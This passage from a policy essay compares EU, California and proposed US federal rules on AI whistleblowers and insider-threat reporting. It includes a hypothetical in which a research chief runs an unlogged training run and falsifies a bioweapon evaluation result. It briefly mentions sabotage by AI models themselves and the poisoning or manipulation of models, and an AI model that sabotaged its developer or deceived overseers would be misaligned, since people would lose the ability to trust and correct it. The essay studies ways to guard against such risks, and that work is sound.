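In Europe, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Delaney and colleagues note that companies that sign the code must protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. Signatories must also describe their security measures to the European AI Office. Companies that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. SB 53 sets no standard for protection against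 insiders, and an American developer mostly has to keep the promises it has chosen to make.

European staff also have wider protection. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. An engineer in Paris could report directly to an outside authority on reasonable grounds, even if managing risk was not part of their job. But the directive protects reports of breaches, and the Act applies less clearly to models used only inside a company, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer could find that the conduct they reported was not covered by the Act.

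### Federal proposals

No federal law protects AI staff specifically. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security failure or lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI by theft or other means (US Senate, 2025). It would also protect reports of violations of federal law and of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI.

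Under the bill, someone who saw an executive copying weights could report the security lapse that made it possible, even if nobody had been injured. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), a summary of the bill, says it covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and lets them report to Congress, a regulator, law enforcement or a supervisor able to deal with the problem. Someone who proved retaliation would get their job back and twice their lost pay, with interest. An engineer on $300,000 a year who spent 18 months out of work would get $900,000 before interest. Companies could not use an arbitration clause to keep the case out of court.

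*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the bill's standard suits AI better than California's, because many serious risks aren't yet illegal and an employee can rarely show that 50 people might die. It adds that courts have applied the words "substantial and specific danger" to government employees for decades. Most states protect only reports of broken laws, with New York the main exception. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with protections nearly identical to those in the whistleblower bill.

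A company might object that a broader standard lets staff take trade secrets to any member of Congress because they disagree with a release. That is a real drawback, though the employee would still need a reasonable belief in a particular danger, and the bill doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or private safety groups. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups backed the bill. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

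Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico made public on 16 October, deals mainly with dangerous models. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department and maintain protections for whistleblowers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk of a catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Because these evaluators are outsiders, an executive could not prevent a report simply by ordering a subordinate to stay silent. But the duty concerns the risk from a model, so an evaluator who learned only that an executive had lied might not have to report it.

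The draft would also override state rules on incident reports, audits and public disclosure. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended common federal standards for incident reports and for public disclosure of testing. In a statement that thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that states should keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators, and that the draft would let them keep their whistleblower laws. But California's SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the state's AI safety rules. If a federal law overrode most of those rules, employees would have fewer violations to report and would depend more on showing a catastrophic danger to be protected. The draft's own protections might make up for this, depending on their wording.

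Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft as a whole "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, said it was weaker in places than existing state laws, including on how soon companies must report. Both comments appear in a post by thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Wiblin also opposed the draft, but understood why a company that has fought with the Trump administration would not want to give federal officials broad discretion. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state law.

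According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would also require incident reports and outside reviews, and its July version would have replaced the state laws on frontier safety. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the stronger version probably has a better chance next year than it did in the summer.

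The White House has so far preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of directors. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee would receive reports from the teams that run the controls, the internal team that checks them, and the outside auditor.

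The committee is the accord's most useful idea for dealing with senior insiders, because it would let an internal auditor reach directors without going through the chief executive, as Cynthia Cooper did at WorldCom. But the accord's four layers cover how models behave, and none gives staff a channel to report a colleague. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audits. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant step that should give people more confidence in each company's technology.

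### An unlogged training run and an altered result

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 an engineer at a large developer in California sees that the research chief has started a training run with the logging switched off. Later that day the engineer opens the results of a test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The result has changed from a fail on Friday to a pass, and the file's history shows the chief's login.

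SB 53 requires only reasonable cause, so the engineer doesn't have to rule out an innocent explanation, such as that the log crashed and the chief corrected a scoring error. But the engineer has to be a covered employee. Someone who runs safety evaluations almost certainly is, while someone who maintains the cluster would have to rely on the general whistleblower law.

The altered test is a plausible sign of catastrophic danger because it concerns a biological weapon. The unlogged run is less clearly covered. If the company's published framework promises to log every run, the chief has probably made the company breach it, and the engineer can report that. If the framework doesn't mention logging, the run may not violate anything.

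For a covered employee, the protection then depends on whom the engineer tells:

| Recipient | Does SB 53's special protection apply? |
|---|---|
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| The engineer's manager | Yes, even if the manager is the research chief |
| A covered colleague with authority to investigate | Yes |
| The company's anonymous channel | Probably, if the person who reads it has such authority |
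| The Office of Emergency Services | Not on the list, though the general law may apply |
| A colleague without such authority, METR or a journalist | No |

The Office of Emergency Services is strangely missing from the list of protected recipients, even though SB 53 requires it to accept incident reports from members of the public. An engineer who therefore reported to it might have weaker protection than one who wrote to the attorney general. Telling the research chief would be protected but unwise, since the chief could restore the file.

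The engineer has no deadline because the engineer has no duty to report. If the engineer uses the anonymous channel on 3 February, the company must give an update by about 3 March. It must share the report with officers and directors within the quarter, so the directors might not hear of it until early May. A bank in the same position would have had to file its report two months before that.

The company may never have to report either act to the state. Nobody has been hurt and the model didn't deceive anyone, so there is no critical safety incident. If New York and Illinois define such incidents as California does, their 72-hour reporting deadlines probably wouldn't apply either.

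If the company later releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Publishing the altered result could therefore break the law, unless the company believed it in good faith and had acted reasonably. The directors could rely on that exception if the research chief had deceived them, but this would be much harder once they had read the engineer's report. The engineer therefore has a good reason to report in writing before the release. If the company quietly restores the true result before publishing, it can release an honest summary without mentioning the research chief.

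If the model stays inside the company, the company publishes no summary. It would still regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. A false result in that summary could break the same rule, but officials see only the summary, not the file's history.

### Should AI developers have to report suspicion?

American banks must report a suspected crime by one of their own officers. AI developers, by contrast, can mostly choose whether to report, and their staff are mostly allowed to report but not required to. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the closest published proposal to the duty on banks, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026.

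Senate bill S. 5601 would require some Pentagon AI suppliers to report "known or suspected" incidents such as theft, sabotage or manipulation of their models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). It would apply to companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, and that have either spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or used a model from a company that has. They would submit information about these incidents with any bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would have to report anything that posed an acute national security risk within 72 hours, and the Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress. An earlier bill by Gillibrand would also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting the theft of a model or the poisoning of its training data, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure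 and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026).

S. 5601 differs from the state laws in covering "suspected" incidents. Under SB 53, a developer can wait to see whether a theft leads to an injury before reporting it. The Senate bill would require a developer to report a well-founded suspicion that its research chief had tampered with a model, if the incident was material.

The best argument for such a duty is that it takes a decision away from people who have reasons to make it badly. Reporting the research chief voluntarily means choosing a conflict, but a compliance officer under a duty could say that the law required the report. An outside body could also combine warnings about the same person from different years or employers. With the invented numbers used at the start, a duty that raised both the chance that a witness reports and the chance that the recipient acts from 50% to 70%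 would roughly double the overall chance of action, from 12% to about 24%. Nobody knows whether a duty would have that large an effect, and the evidence from staff with secret clearances is thin.

The volume of reports would be a much smaller problem for AI than for banking, where thousands of banks file millions of reports, many of them defensive. There are only a handful of frontier developers. If ten developers each filed 200 reports a year and an official spent two hours on each, reviewing them would take 4,000 hours a year, the work of two to three full-time staff.

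Deciding what people should report is harder. Banks must report suspected crimes, and most bankers can recognize embezzlement. At an AI company, leaving a test out of a safety evaluation may not be a crime, and researchers often start odd training runs. A duty to report anything suspicious would cover policy disputes and honest errors, and might discourage staff from trying unusual experiments. A law could avoid most of these problems by covering only a short list of acts: copying weights without permission, secretly altering a model, and knowingly falsifying a safety result.

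Suspicion can also fall on people for bad reasons. Senator Jim Banks singled out Chinese nationals at American AI companies when arguing for reports on potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. A company worried about its Pentagon contracts might report a Chinese engineer for a download it would ignore if the chief executive had made it. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the company to describe the suspected conduct and forbidding it to treat nationality as grounds for a report.

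Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some people would prefer to keep reporting voluntary because companies may be more candid when a report can't lead to a penalty. That may work for accidents, where the staff involved mostly want to learn what went wrong, but it is a poor fit for misuse by an executive who can decide that the company won't report anything.

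S. 5601 would send the reports to the Pentagon, which also buys from the companies filing them, so a company might fear that it would lose its next contract if it reported honestly. Banks report to a Treasury bureau that buys nothing from them. Developers that do little military work would not have to report under the bill, however powerful their models. A file of every developer's suspected security failures would also interest foreign spies and any administration looking for leverage over a company it disliked. These are reasons to choose an independent civilian agency and restrict access to the reports, as California already does with its own.

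A narrow duty seems worth having, at least for suspected theft of weights and secret changes to models, where waiting for an injury defeats the purpose. But a duty placed only on the company would not solve the hardest case, because the research chief or chief executive might decide what the company suspects. Britain's rule for banks is a better model, since an employee can meet the duty by reporting directly to the National Crime Agency. An AI version could let any employee or contractor file with the agency, forbid the company to tell the suspect, and protect the person who filed from a lawsuit by the accused, which SB 53 does not do.
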